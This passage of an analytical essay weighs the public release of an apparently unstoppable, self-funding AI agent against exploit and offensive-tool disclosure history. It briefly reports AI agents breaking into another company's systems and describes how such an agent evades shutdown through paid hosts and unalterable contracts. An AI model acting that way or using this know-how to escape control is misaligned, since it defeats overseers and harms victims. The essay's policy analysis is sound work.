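| Chip makers | Decide which chips they keep vouching for, or build in licences | Honest customers depend on the same protections |
| Cloud companies | Close the accounts of customers who host a harmful agent | Other hosts can take over |
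| Model hosts | Stop offering a model, or refuse to run it for an agent | People keep the copies they have |
| Exchanges | Refuse to change an agent's money into dollars or euros | They control only their own customers |
| Stablecoin issuers | Freeze their own tokens | They have no power over other currencies |
| Blockchain operators | Agree on a change to the network's rules | Many users object to exceptions |
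| Regulators and courts | Punish people who build, fund or host a harmful agent | They must find the people first |

Most of these powers belong to companies that can use them quickly. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issue two large stablecoins, already freeze tokens in response to sanctions. But each defender controls only part of the system, and most would bear the burden of acting while others benefited. An exchange that turns away suspicious customers loses their fees whether or not anyone else acts.

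Some defences work automatically, such as circuit breakers, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as halting the activity of one agent or a whole market once it crosses a set threshold. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that buy and sell, recommends building market-wide breakers into exchanges or the rules of a blockchain. A malicious developer who leaves safeguards out of an agent still can't remove them from an exchange. But market-wide breakers are meant for sudden disruption, so they wouldn't help much against slow fraud, such as an agent that defrauds one pensioner a week.

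Qu and colleagues suggest changing the environment agents operate in instead of regulating the agents directly. Cloud companies could watch for unusual patterns of programs renting computers for themselves, and online services could make fully automated use more expensive or check that a customer is human.

Defenders can learn from Russell's design. Costanza attracts hosts with a bounty, so a cloud company that looks only for programs renting their own servers would miss it. The company also needs to consider what its human customers are being paid to run. Shevlane and Dafoe count this kind of insight as a benefit to defenders, but the company could learn it from the whitepaper in ten minutes, without the code.

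Against a more dangerous agent, even the best available defences might be too weak or do too much damage. *The Closing Window* warns that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous system that could copy itself and adapt might be extraordinarily difficult. It cites a report from RAND, a research organisation, that considers extreme measures such as shutting down the global internet or using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics on the ground.

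Costanza is nowhere near that dangerous, and a harmful copy of it would probably be vulnerable to much milder measures. One interviewee in Hu and colleagues' study of trustless agents said that most such agents would collapse if somebody cut off their data feeds or their access to outside services. Defenders have ways to limit these agents, but none is like a patch, which one company can write once and send to everyone.

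### What the law can do

The best test of the law so far involves Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that runs as a set of smart contracts on Ethereum. It pools many people's deposits so that an observer can't tell which withdrawal belongs to whom. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the contracts, but the contracts kept running.

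Six users sued the Treasury, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law behind the sanctions allows the government to block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, alter them or keep anyone else from using them. They recognised that this left a dangerous technology outside the law, but said it was up to Congress to fix that. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

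The ruling concerns one statute and binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but it still complicates any plan to use sanctions against an unstoppable agent. The Treasury lost because nobody controlled the contracts, and Russell is proud that the same is true of Costanza.

Prosecutors had more success against Tornado Cash's developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the two more serious charges, which concerned money laundering and sanctions.

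These cases don't mean that writing an unchangeable contract is itself a crime. Allen and colleagues explain that FinCEN, the US agency that polices money laundering, distinguishes people who only use cryptocurrency from those who exchange or administer it for others, and that in 2019 it placed mixers in the second group, which is regulated. The argument against the developers was that they were running a regulated business by keeping a service going, not that they had written the original code.

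Allen and colleagues point out that with an unstoppable agent, it is much less clear who keeps the service going. In Costanza's case, the candidates include Russell, who built it and then left; the donors who pay for it; and the hosts who each run it for a few minutes. A host who knowingly ran a fraud would be an easier target than a developer who left years earlier, but there might be hundreds of hosts in dozens of countries.

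Qu and colleagues discuss giving an unstoppable agent a limited legal identity, so that victims could sue it and a court could fine it or require it to carry insurance. They warn that people would use the agent as a shield, blaming it for harm they had planned themselves. They prefer to make the agent's money open to seizure and to keep some liability for anyone who helped deploy it or profited from it. That sounds sensible, though a court order alone can't seize money held in a contract that no one can alter. They also concede that legal risk may not deter people who act anonymously or out of ideology.

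Legislators could learn most of this from Tornado Cash, which had been in the courts for years by the time Russell published his code. Costanza adds the problem of an AI model making the decisions. A lawyer can use it to work through that problem without any victims or suspects. That may be its clearest advantage over a real case, but it also gives a busy regulator a reason to put the problem off.

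### Whether anyone has acted

No defender appears to have changed anything because of Costanza. In the seven months since its release, no chip maker, cloud company, exchange, stablecoin issuer or regulator has publicly cited it as a reason for a new rule or product. Some may have taken note privately, since companies rarely announce what prompted an internal review, but a public warning should have led to some public response by now.

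The changes in 2026 had other causes. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February, before Costanza became public, and made only minor clarifications in April. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios, OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before that breach.

OpenAI acted within months of an incident that embarrassed it and harmed another company, whereas Costanza embarrassed nobody, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to warn people gently. Released tools have sometimes prompted defenders to act, as Firesheep did in 2010 by making it easy to hijack strangers' web accounts, but the companies that ran those websites had angry users and a known remedy. Costanza's payload is harmless, so it puts no such pressure on anyone, and its design leaves defenders without an obvious remedy.

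### A rough sum

The release's net effect on safety is the harm it helps defenders prevent minus the harm it helps attackers cause. Nobody can currently measure either amount, but a calculation with invented numbers shows which estimates matter most.

Let H be the harm that unstoppable agents would do over the next five years if Russell had published nothing. Let d be the chance that the release prompts defenders to act when they otherwise wouldn't have, and r the share of the harm they would then prevent. Let a be the proportion by which the release increases the harm, by helping attackers. Then, ignoring the small share of the added harm that defenders would also prevent,

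net benefit = (d × r × H) − (a × H)

Suppose H is $100 million, d is 10%, r is 20% and a is 1%. Defenders avert 0.10 × 0.20 × $100 million, or $2 million, of harm. Attackers add 0.01 × $100 million, or $1 million, so the release reduces harm by $1 million. Changing any one of the three percentages can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Harm averted | Harm added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | +$1.0 million |
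| Defenders less likely to act (d = 2%) | $0.4 million | $1.0 million | −$0.6 million |
| Weaker remedies (r = 5%) | $0.5 million | $1.0 million | −$0.5 million |
| More help to attackers (a = 3%) | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | −$1.0 million |

Changing H never reverses the result. If the threat were ten times as large, the starting numbers would give a benefit of $10 million, and the unfavourable ones would give losses ten times as large. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise argue that greater potential harm amplifies the consequences of publishing in either direction. So insisting that unstoppable agents are terribly dangerous doesn't help Russell show that publishing the code was wise.

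The release does good only if a is smaller than d × r. For an ordinary software flaw, d might be 90% and r might be 95%, so publishing would be worthwhile even if it increased the harm by 85%. With the starting numbers for Costanza, publishing stops being worthwhile once the increase passes 2%. An argument that works well for software flaws can therefore fail for Costanza, even if releasing Costanza helps attackers much less than publishing a flaw does.

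The most doubtful estimate is d, the chance that defenders act because of the release. It has to be above 5% if the other starting numbers stay the same. Seven months of silence don't prove d is lower, because five years gives a regulator plenty of time to come across Costanza, perhaps after someone else's agent has done real damage. But hardly any defenders have heard the warning, so it can't have averted much harm yet, while anyone who wants the code can already download it.

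Even a positive result wouldn't settle whether Russell should have published the code, because he had other options. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing the different ways of disclosing something. Suppose he had published the whitepaper and run the agent in public, but kept the code to himself. Defenders might have been slightly less likely to act, say 8%, and attackers might have gained much less, say 0.4%. The net benefit would then be

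(0.08 × 0.20 × $100 million) − (0.004 × $100 million) = $1.2 million

which is better than the $1 million from releasing everything. The code is worth publishing only if it persuades or equips enough additional defenders to make up for the additional attackers, and so far nobody has named one.

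## How exploit proofs of concept are disclosed

For decades, computer security researchers have published code that attackers can use, and some have counted the attacks that followed. If Costanza is similar enough to that code, their disclosure rules and attack counts are a better guide to its effects than invented percentages.

### What researchers publish

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in somebody else's software, for example to run commands on a computer without permission. An exploit proof of concept does this only to show that the flaw is real, so researchers often have it do something harmless, such as opening the calculator. Someone else could replace this harmless payload, as they could Costanza's.

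Some proofs of concept are much more complete than others. Breaking into a well-protected device often requires exploiting several flaws in sequence. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, typically publishes code for only one of these flaws, so an attacker has to supply the rest. According to the security company Malwarebytes (2021), most researchers deliberately leave parts out, but some publish full working exploits that even people with very little skill can use.

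### From full disclosure to deadlines

Supporters of full disclosure believed that companies would fix their products quickly only under public pressure. Bilge and Dumitras (2012) point out in *Before We Knew It* that these supporters expected publication to cause more attacks and counted on those attacks to make companies hurry. Their opponents thought this would do too much harm to customers.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded group that passes reports of flaws to the companies responsible, adopted a compromise in October 2000. CERT/CC (2000) told readers of Bugtraq, a security mailing list, that it would disclose flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It still declined to publish exploits, the code for attacking those flaws, as the magazine Government Technology reported at the time.

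CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline is still in force. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that without responsible publication, people who find flaws often feel they have to go public to force a company to act, and that a shorter deadline wouldn't help because large organisations already find 45 days difficult. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Before publishing, it shares the flaw with trusted people who can help fix it.

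For more than a decade, Google's researchers let companies choose when the details of a security flaw would be published. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Google's Project Zero team now gives companies 90 days to release a patch. If a company meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days for people to install the patch and then publishes the details. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, or up to 14 days later if a patch is nearly ready. Companies get only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

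Project Zero rarely has to carry out its threat. By July 2025 it had published 95 flaws without a patch, out of 2,131 with a 90-day deadline, which gives a success rate of

1 − (95 ÷ 2,131) ≈ 95.5%

One company's response time also improved by 40% over seven years. These figures are good evidence for deadlines but weak evidence for releasing code, because a detailed description published on the same day might have put as much pressure on the companies.

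Project Zero releases proof-of-concept code to help network administrators decide which patches to install first and to give security experts something real to test their defences against. The team accepts that attackers may quickly reuse a complete exploit, but says its own code almost always needs substantial further work before attackers can use it.

In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing flaws earlier, within about a week of reporting them. Each announcement names the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). The change was meant to help manufacturers that use other companies' components in their products, since they may not know that a fix is coming. Willis, a member of the team, called the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, includes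 a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

### A legal duty to tell regulators

Disclosure was mostly voluntary until recently. *Get Ready*, by the lawyers Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), describes the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act as a move to binding legal requirements. Since September 11, 2026, the Act has required manufacturers of connected hardware and software to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting.

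Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, manufacturers have 24 hours from learning of a reportable problem to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a full notification. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and usually also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. TechTarget notes that manufacturers don't have to report flaws they patched before anyone exploited them. From December 2027 they must also have a coordinated disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

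These duties fall on manufacturers, so they don't settle whether an independent researcher should publish an exploit. They also wouldn't have required Russell to report anything when he launched Costanza, because nobody was exploiting a flaw in it.

### The exploit that GitHub removed

In March 2021, Microsoft released emergency patches for four flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* reports that Hafnium, a state-sponsored Chinese group, had already been exploiting the flaws since January. At least ten such groups eventually exploited them, and attackers infected as many as 100,000 servers. A week after the patches were released, about 125,000 servers still lacked them.

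A security researcher, Nguyen Jang, then published a proof of concept on GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft. GitHub took it down. According to CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, GitHub said the code broke its rules because attackers were actively exploiting the flaw. Jang said that publishing it would prompt organisations to install the patch. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, agreed that exploit code can encourage patching. Other analysts replied that some small organisations didn't have the resources to patch quickly.

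Microsoft's ownership made the removal look self-interested. However, SecurityWeek reported that GitHub had also removed exploits for other companies' products.

It is hard to tell how much Jang's code could have helped anyone. He said he had deliberately broken it, "just for trolling the reader", but Malwarebytes relayed a report that it needed only slight modification to work. Having to fix it would have stopped a beginner but probably not a competent programmer, and the state-sponsored groups had exploits of their own.

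The security company Tenable criticised GitHub's removal of the code in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, arguing that it kept defenders from analysing the code while attackers carried on. Tenable also thought it foolish to assume that deleting the code from GitHub made it unavailable. These complaints partly conflict, because defenders could also have found the remaining copies.

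GitHub then proposed banning exploits that supported active attacks, and discussed the draft with security researchers for a month. The final version was more permissive. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly allowed "dual-use" research, which can serve both attackers and defenders, and promised to assume that people who posted it meant well. Its current rules let it restrict such code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using the site itself to deliver their attacks. It usually makes people log in to see the code, and the owner can appeal.

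Code like Costanza's would easily comply with these rules, which concern "technical harms" such as downtime and lost data. An agent that swindled people might cause neither. Even if GitHub removed such code, the agents already running would keep running.

### What happened after publication

Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the security company Symantec, studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the public knows about it. They took malicious files that analysts had linked to known flaws and checked whether any had appeared before the flaw became public, using Symantec's records of about 300 million files downloaded onto 11 million computers.

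One study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and attacks on 15 of the flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

The largest increases may partly reflect a change of measure, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and anti-virus detections afterwards. They also studied the disclosure of flaws, not the release of exploit code. They had a release date for a public exploit in only four of the 18 cases, and each was within a day of disclosure, so the two effects are almost impossible to separate.

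Most flaws never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploits for 3,164 of the 75,807 flaws it examined over six years. About 4.1% of flaws had one within a year. When exploits did appear, the median delay was two days, but some took much longer, which raised the average to 91 days.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) provides the best evidence on how methods of disclosure compare. It compares flaws that the finder announced publicly right away with flaws that the finder first reported privately, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more of the potential targets. The effect was greater when many flaws were disclosed at the same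 time, perhaps because security staff were busy.

The total number of attacks was about the same under full disclosure and private reporting, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Writing in LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure also made defenders act faster, since attackers move on once an attack stops working, and they don't conclude that private reporting is better.

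Kenna Security, a company that helped organisations decide which flaws to fix first, commissioned two studies of exploit code, with analysis by the research firm Cyentia. *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* covers 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers went on to exploit. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks happened 47 days earlier on average. A chart shows that 24.1% of exploit code appeared before the patch, though the text gives the figure as "about a third".

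The follow-up, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and uses repair records from nearly 500 organisations. It estimates the shift at 98 days. Cyentia warns against overinterpreting the difference from 47 days, because the gap widens the longer researchers keep counting.

Cyentia also tested whether publishing exploit code early helps defenders. Organisations took about 63 days on average to fix a flaw when the code came before the patch, compared with 53 when the patch came first, so early code was not associated with faster fixes. Security companies also tended to produce detection signatures, the patterns their software uses to spot an attack, more slowly when the code came first. This was evidence against the possibility that attacks only seemed to come earlier because the code helped those companies recognise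 them. Cyentia concluded that releasing exploits before patches helps attackers more than defenders.

### Why the figures don't prove that code causes attacks

In the larger Kenna study, 6.5% of flaws had public exploit code, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. The share of flaws that attackers exploited was therefore

1.3 ÷ 6.5 = 20%

among those with public code, and

(3.7 − 1.3) ÷ (100 − 6.5) ≈ 2.6%

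among the rest. Flaws with public code were nearly eight times as likely to attract attacks.

Such a gap could appear even if attackers never read published code. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, 200 easy to exploit and 800 hard. Attackers, on their own, exploit half of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Researchers also prefer easy flaws, so they publish code for 160 easy ones and 40 hard ones.

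| | Number of flaws | Flaws attackers exploit | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| With public code | 200 | 80 easy + 2 hard = 82 | 41% |
| Without public code | 800 | 20 easy + 38 hard = 58 | 7.25% |

Here, flaws with public exploit code are more than five times as likely to be attacked, even though the code has no effect, because researchers and attackers favor the same flaws.

Attacks can also prompt researchers to publish exploit code. The Exchange flaws had public code and an enormous number of attacks, but many of the attacks came before the code. In the smaller Kenna study, attackers had exploited 21.1% of the flaws before any code became public.

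The larger study tested only two other explanations for the 98-day shift, so its claim to have ruled out every alternative is too strong. The smaller study is more careful. It mentions possible confounding factors and suggests that exploit code often appears around the time of a patch because people have just realised the flaw is important.

An experiment that randomly chose which exploits to publish could settle the matter, but few researchers would want to risk a hospital being hacked as a result. Even without one, it is reasonable to believe that public code brings attacks forward. Attackers save work by using it, and the Kenna studies found earlier attacks in the cases where that would be expected. It is much less certain that public code increases the total number of attacks. Among the exploited flaws Kenna studied, those with public code attracted nearly 15 times as much activity as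 those without, but much of that difference could reflect which flaws people chose to write code for.

### What AI has done to the timetable

The data in all these studies come from 2020 or earlier, before AI models could do much of an attacker's work. Patches have always revealed information about the flaws they fix, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Working out an exploit from that comparison used to take skill and patience. In May 2026, The Decoder reported one researcher's account of using AI to turn a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes.

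That is a single account, and harder flaws may take longer. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined wider statistics on disclosure and exploitation, and found that AI was measurably changing how quickly flaws are discovered and exploited.

An attacker may not even need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch. This is a problem for open-source projects, whose volunteers often discuss a flaw among themselves before releasing a fix. It is also a problem for Project Zero's early announcements. These name only a product, so they reveal less than a rumour about a particular flaw, but such an alert is now more useful to attackers than it was when Willis distinguished alerts from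 blueprints.

Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the change applies in 2027 and was made because somebody else is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Project Zero is moving more gradually, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. Shepherd (2026), in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, describes the aim as coping with an "AI vulnerability avalanche".

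A simple calculation shows why rediscovery matters. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2% chance of finding a particular flaw on any given day. Over 90 days, the chance of finding it is

1 − 0.998⁹⁰ ≈ 16.5%

If AI raised the daily chance to 1%, the figure for 90 days would be

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 59.5%

and cutting the deadline to 30 days would bring it down to

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26.0%

The shorter deadline helps only if the company can write a patch in 30 days, and CERT/CC doubted that many large organisations could. People also have to install the patch, and a deadline for the company doesn't make them do it sooner. In the smaller Kenna study, organisations took about a month after a patch came out to fix half of their vulnerable machines, and about five months to fix 80%.

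AI weakens the objection to publishing exploits after a patch is released. If an attacker with AI can build an exploit from the patch in half an hour, a published exploit saves them only half an hour. Publishing exploit code before a patch exists can still help attackers considerably.

### How much of this applies to Costanza

Disclosure deadlines depend on a named flaw, someone who can fix it, and a date after which the exploit loses its value. Costanza involves no named flaw and nobody who could fix one, and it has such a date only in a weak form.

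An exploit attacks a specific mistake in a specific product, whereas Costanza works as designed. Project Zero's early announcements list the company that received the report, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline, but for Costanza, Russell could have given only the date.

There is also no vendor to send the report to. The nearest precedent is Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws that affected processors from several manufacturers. Project Zero extended its disclosure deadline to 216 days for them. The case shows that coordinated disclosure can work with many companies at once, but those companies agreed that something was wrong.

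When a company declines to fix a reported problem, Project Zero publishes the details and treats the problem as an ordinary bug, which people are generally free to discuss. Russell could argue that this rule covers Costanza, since a chip maker would presumably reply that its chips were working properly. But the rule exists to make companies assess reports carefully, and it is based on the assumption that a problem not worth fixing isn't very dangerous. Russell thinks the machinery behind Costanza is dangerous, so he can't comfortably rely on the rule.

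The biggest difference is that an exploit generally loses value once a patch is available, though not all at once, because some people never install patches. According to Bilge and Dumitras, some buyers of secret exploits pay in instalments and stop if a patch appears. They also describe attackers who sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public, apparently to use it as much as possible.

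Costanza's code might become outdated as manufacturers retire the hardware it relies on, but nobody can say when, and a programmer could adapt it. Better open-weight models could also make the same infrastructure more useful to an attacker. Waiting 90 days before publishing would have given defenders time to prepare, but the code would have been just as useful to attackers afterward.

The rules of coordinated disclosure barely cover a system like Russell's, so he didn't break them, but they don't give him much support either. Project Zero defends releasing exploit code partly by arguing that the code is incomplete, whereas Costanza is a complete system that has run in public.

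He has a better argument in Project Zero's practice of publishing details even after a patch is out, so that other researchers can learn from them and design software that prevents whole classes of flaws. Studying Costanza could similarly help people plan for unstoppable agents in general. But the details of a patched flaw endanger fewer people as more of them install the patch, and nothing comparable reduces the danger of publishing Costanza.

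In Mitra and Ransbotham's data, full disclosure didn't increase the total number of attacks because the attacks that started sooner also ended sooner, probably once defenders had put countermeasures in place. This finding is less reassuring for Costanza because, if publishing the code for an unstoppable agent makes harmful copies appear sooner, defenders have no patch that would end them sooner.

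## What happened to offensive tools after release

Information Security Buzz's *Expert On Malware Gangs Love Open Source Offensive Hacking Tools* (2020) defines an "offensive security tool" as any software with offensive hacking abilities that people can download free or under an open-source licence, which includes single exploits. For judging Costanza, it is more useful to define an offensive tool more narrowly, as a reusable system for attacking computers rather than a proof of concept for one flaw. An exploit for one flaw stops working on a computer once its owner installs the patch, but a tool that can attack many kinds of target may stay useful for years.

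Costanza doesn't attack anyone's computer, so it isn't an offensive tool. But its deployment stack is closer to an offensive tool than to an exploit, because other people can repurpose the whole system.

### Ransomware published as a lesson

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment for the key. In August 2015 Utku Sen, a security researcher in Turkey, published the source code of a working example called Hidden Tear. SecurityWeek's *Educational Ransomware Abused by Cybercriminals* quotes him describing it as a sample "which can be modified for specific purposes". It came with a legal warning to use it only for education.

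Sen said he wanted to help students and beginners, who had no readable example to learn from. In November he said Hidden Tear was also a trap for "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who rely on other people's programs. He hoped they would choose his ransomware over better versions, so that he could rescue their victims.

Sen had prepared for this by deliberately weakening Hidden Tear's encryption. The program also locked only the files in a particular test folder, and did nothing if the folder didn't exist, according to *Hidden tear and its spin offs*, a Securelist analysis by the security company Kaspersky. Sen then published EDA2, which had stronger encryption, and instead hid a weakness in the software criminals would use to collect victims' keys.

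Many of his colleagues objected. Yonathan Klijnsma, a security researcher, protested from the first day and asked GitHub to remove the code. A malware researcher argued in MalwareTech's *Backdoored Ransomware for Educational Purposes* (2016) that ransomware was so simple that nobody needed a working program to understand it. He said he could explain it to non-programmers in fewer than 500 words, and did so in one paragraph.

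### What criminals did with the code

Within five months, criminals were using Hidden Tear. The security company Trend Micro found a version called Cryptear.B on a hacked Paraguayan website, disguised as an installer for Adobe Flash Player. It demanded 2,000 Brazilian reais, about $500. By mistake, the program encrypted the decryption key along with the files, so victims might not have recovered anything even if they had paid. SecurityWeek later reported that Sen said he had broken Cryptear.B's encryption. Researchers also cracked Linux.Encoder, another descendant of Hidden Tear. Its makers released three versions, none with secure encryption.

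Kaspersky's analyst looked for more samples and found another 24. Sen had planned for greedy criminals, but many of them were careless. The maker of one early copy had simply removed the limit that confined it to a test folder. Four samples didn't store the key anywhere, and several others tried to contact a placeholder address that didn't work. None had spread widely, and the analyst thought it was possible to recover the files with some computation, because the copiers hadn't fixed the weaknesses in Sen's code.

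### A rescue plan that went wrong

In January 2016, criminals used EDA2 to build ransomware called Magic. They collected their victims' keys on a free web hosting service, where Sen should have been able to retrieve them. But the hosting company, acting responsibly, closed the account and deleted the keys, so this safeguard failed.

Business Insider's *A security researcher created a dangerous virus for fun* reports that Sen hadn't considered this possibility. He blamed his own impatience. He had named EDA2 after Eda, a woman who had encouraged him to publish Hidden Tear. They had since lost touch, and he released EDA2 without extensive testing, hoping she would notice.

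Sen apologised and took EDA2 down. Then someone calling himself jeanclaudevandan said on a help forum that he had made Magic, and he turned out to have a backup of some of the keys. He offered to release them if Sen also removed Hidden Tear and paid three bitcoins, then worth about $1,100. Lawrence Abrams, who ran the forum and had asked Sen to withdraw the code, persuaded jeanclaudevandan to drop the demand for money.

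Sen at first refused the blackmailer's demand to withdraw Hidden Tear. Softpedia's *Security researcher claims political harassment* (2016) quotes him as suspecting a political attack, because Russia and Turkey were in a dispute at the time and he had found pro-Putin statements in the code. He gave in after threats against his employer and withdrew the tool, which other researchers had failed to get him to do. Victims got 15 days to ask for their keys, according to SecurityWeek's *Malware Developers Blackmail Creator of Open-Source Ransomware*.

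The plan did work on another occasion. SecurityWeek's *New EDA2-Based Ransomware Easily Neutralized* describes a criminal who hid a version of EDA2 in what looked like a pirated video game and infected more than 650 computers. Sen used the weakness he had hidden in EDA2 to retrieve every key, and helpers published them. Only three victims, about 0.5%, had paid.

Victims still had to find out that free keys existed. MalwareTech thought it unrealistic to expect even half the victims of such ransomware to get their files back for free, because most wouldn't know which program had infected them or whom to ask. If that was true here, more than 325 of the 650 went without a remedy available online.

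### Why withdrawing the code didn't work

Other people had copied both projects before Sen removed them, and they put the copies back online. In September 2016, about seven months after Sen agreed to withdraw Hidden Tear, Antazo, Gelera and colleagues reported three new descendants in one or two weeks in *New Open Source Ransomware Based on Hidden Tear, EDA2*. One imitated the game Pokémon Go and another a Korean messaging app. The third still had at least one of Sen's safeguards because its developer hadn't finished adapting the code. It searched for Sen's test folder and did nothing without it.

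Trend Micro's *Ransomware Recap* reports that activity peaked in October 2016, fell quickly, and then rose by 142% between January and March 2017. It gives percentages without counts, so the rise may have involved few victims. Another instalment describes later versions whose makers had changed the encryption, so Sen's original weakness could no longer be relied on. MalwareTech had predicted this because Sen had publicly explained where the weaknesses were. The EDA2 entry in WatchGuard's online catalogue, *Ransomware*, refers to hundreds of known variants.

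The evidence that the release led to these copies is unusually good, because two of the programs that Antazo and colleagues examined still contained the words "hidden tear". It is harder to tell how much ransomware there would have been without the release, because experienced criminals already had their own. MalwareTech argued that the copiers were beginners who couldn't have written even barely functional ransomware themselves, and that Sen had drawn them into the business instead of luring anyone away from more dangerous programs.

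Few benefits offset this harm. None of these accounts names a company or authority that improved its defences because of what it learned from Hidden Tear. Weaknesses in Sen's code allowed researchers to write free decryption tools, but those tools mostly undid damage that the code had made possible.

Hidden Tear is the closest parallel to Costanza. In both cases one developer published a complete system, partly to educate people, and made his own version safe with a limit that anyone could remove. Sen took more care than Russell over what copies might do, but his precautions still failed. Hidden Tear was far easier to misuse, though, because a criminal could infect strangers at almost no cost and demand money the same day, without needing funding and hosts as Costanza does.

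Seven months after its release, Hidden Tear had several criminal copies, while no criminal copy of Costanza has come to light in the same time. This counts slightly in Russell's favour, though copies of ransomware are easier to discover because attackers have to reveal the attack to collect a ransom.

### The browser extension that embarrassed websites

In October 2010 Eric Butler, a software developer, released Firesheep, which let anyone on an open wireless network take over other people's accounts on popular websites. Many sites encrypted only the login page. Butler complained in the post announcing the release (codebutler, *Firesheep*, 2010) that people had talked this problem "to death" while the websites ignored it. He wanted the release to make users demand better security.

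Firesheep was free, open-source and easy to use, and Butler's post mentions no safeguards. By December 9 people had downloaded it 919,997 times, according to Butler and Gallagher (2010), in *Firesheep*, a set of slides. That was 46 days after the release, so the average was

919,997 ÷ 46 ≈ 20,000

downloads a day. Nobody knows how many of those people hijacked a stranger's account, as opposed to trying it on their own or just being curious. Krebs on Security (2010) thought Butler had somewhat overstated the threat.

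The remedy was to encrypt every page, using technology that had existed since 1994. Gallagher's *Firesheep, three weeks later* named four of the 25 sites on Firesheep's list in the slides (16%) that had taken steps to protect their users: GitHub, Dropbox, Slicehost and Pivotal Tracker. Hotmail also announced encryption, fourteen years after its launch, but each of its 300 million or more users had to turn it on.

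Facebook followed in January 2011 and also left the setting off by default. iTnews' *Twitter now HTTPS by default* reports that Facebook's setting was still off by default when Twitter began encrypting its pages automatically.

Some of these companies might have acted anyway. Dark Reading's *Facebook Boosts Security With SSL Encryption* points out that Google had made encryption compulsory for Gmail in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep, after finding that it added less than 1% to the load on its servers' processors. Google's example left its competitors with less of an excuse not to encrypt. Firesheep probably sped up their decisions, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

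There is better evidence for one smaller change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a browser extension that steered people to the encrypted versions of websites. On November 12, 2010, 19 days after Firesheep came out, *HTTPS Everywhere 0.3.0.development.1* (Eckersley, 2010) announced a draft "Firesheep" release, named after the tool that had prompted it, with better protection for users of Facebook, Twitter and Hotmail.

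### A password tool and Microsoft's slow repair

Mimikatz, written by the French programmer Benjamin Delpy, extracts passwords from the memory of a Windows computer. According to CIO's *What is Mimikatz?*, Delpy discovered the underlying weakness in 2011 and reported it to Microsoft, which dismissed his report. He stated his aim in the title of a later talk, *Mimikatz, or How to Push Microsoft to Change Some Little Stuff* (Delpy, 2014).

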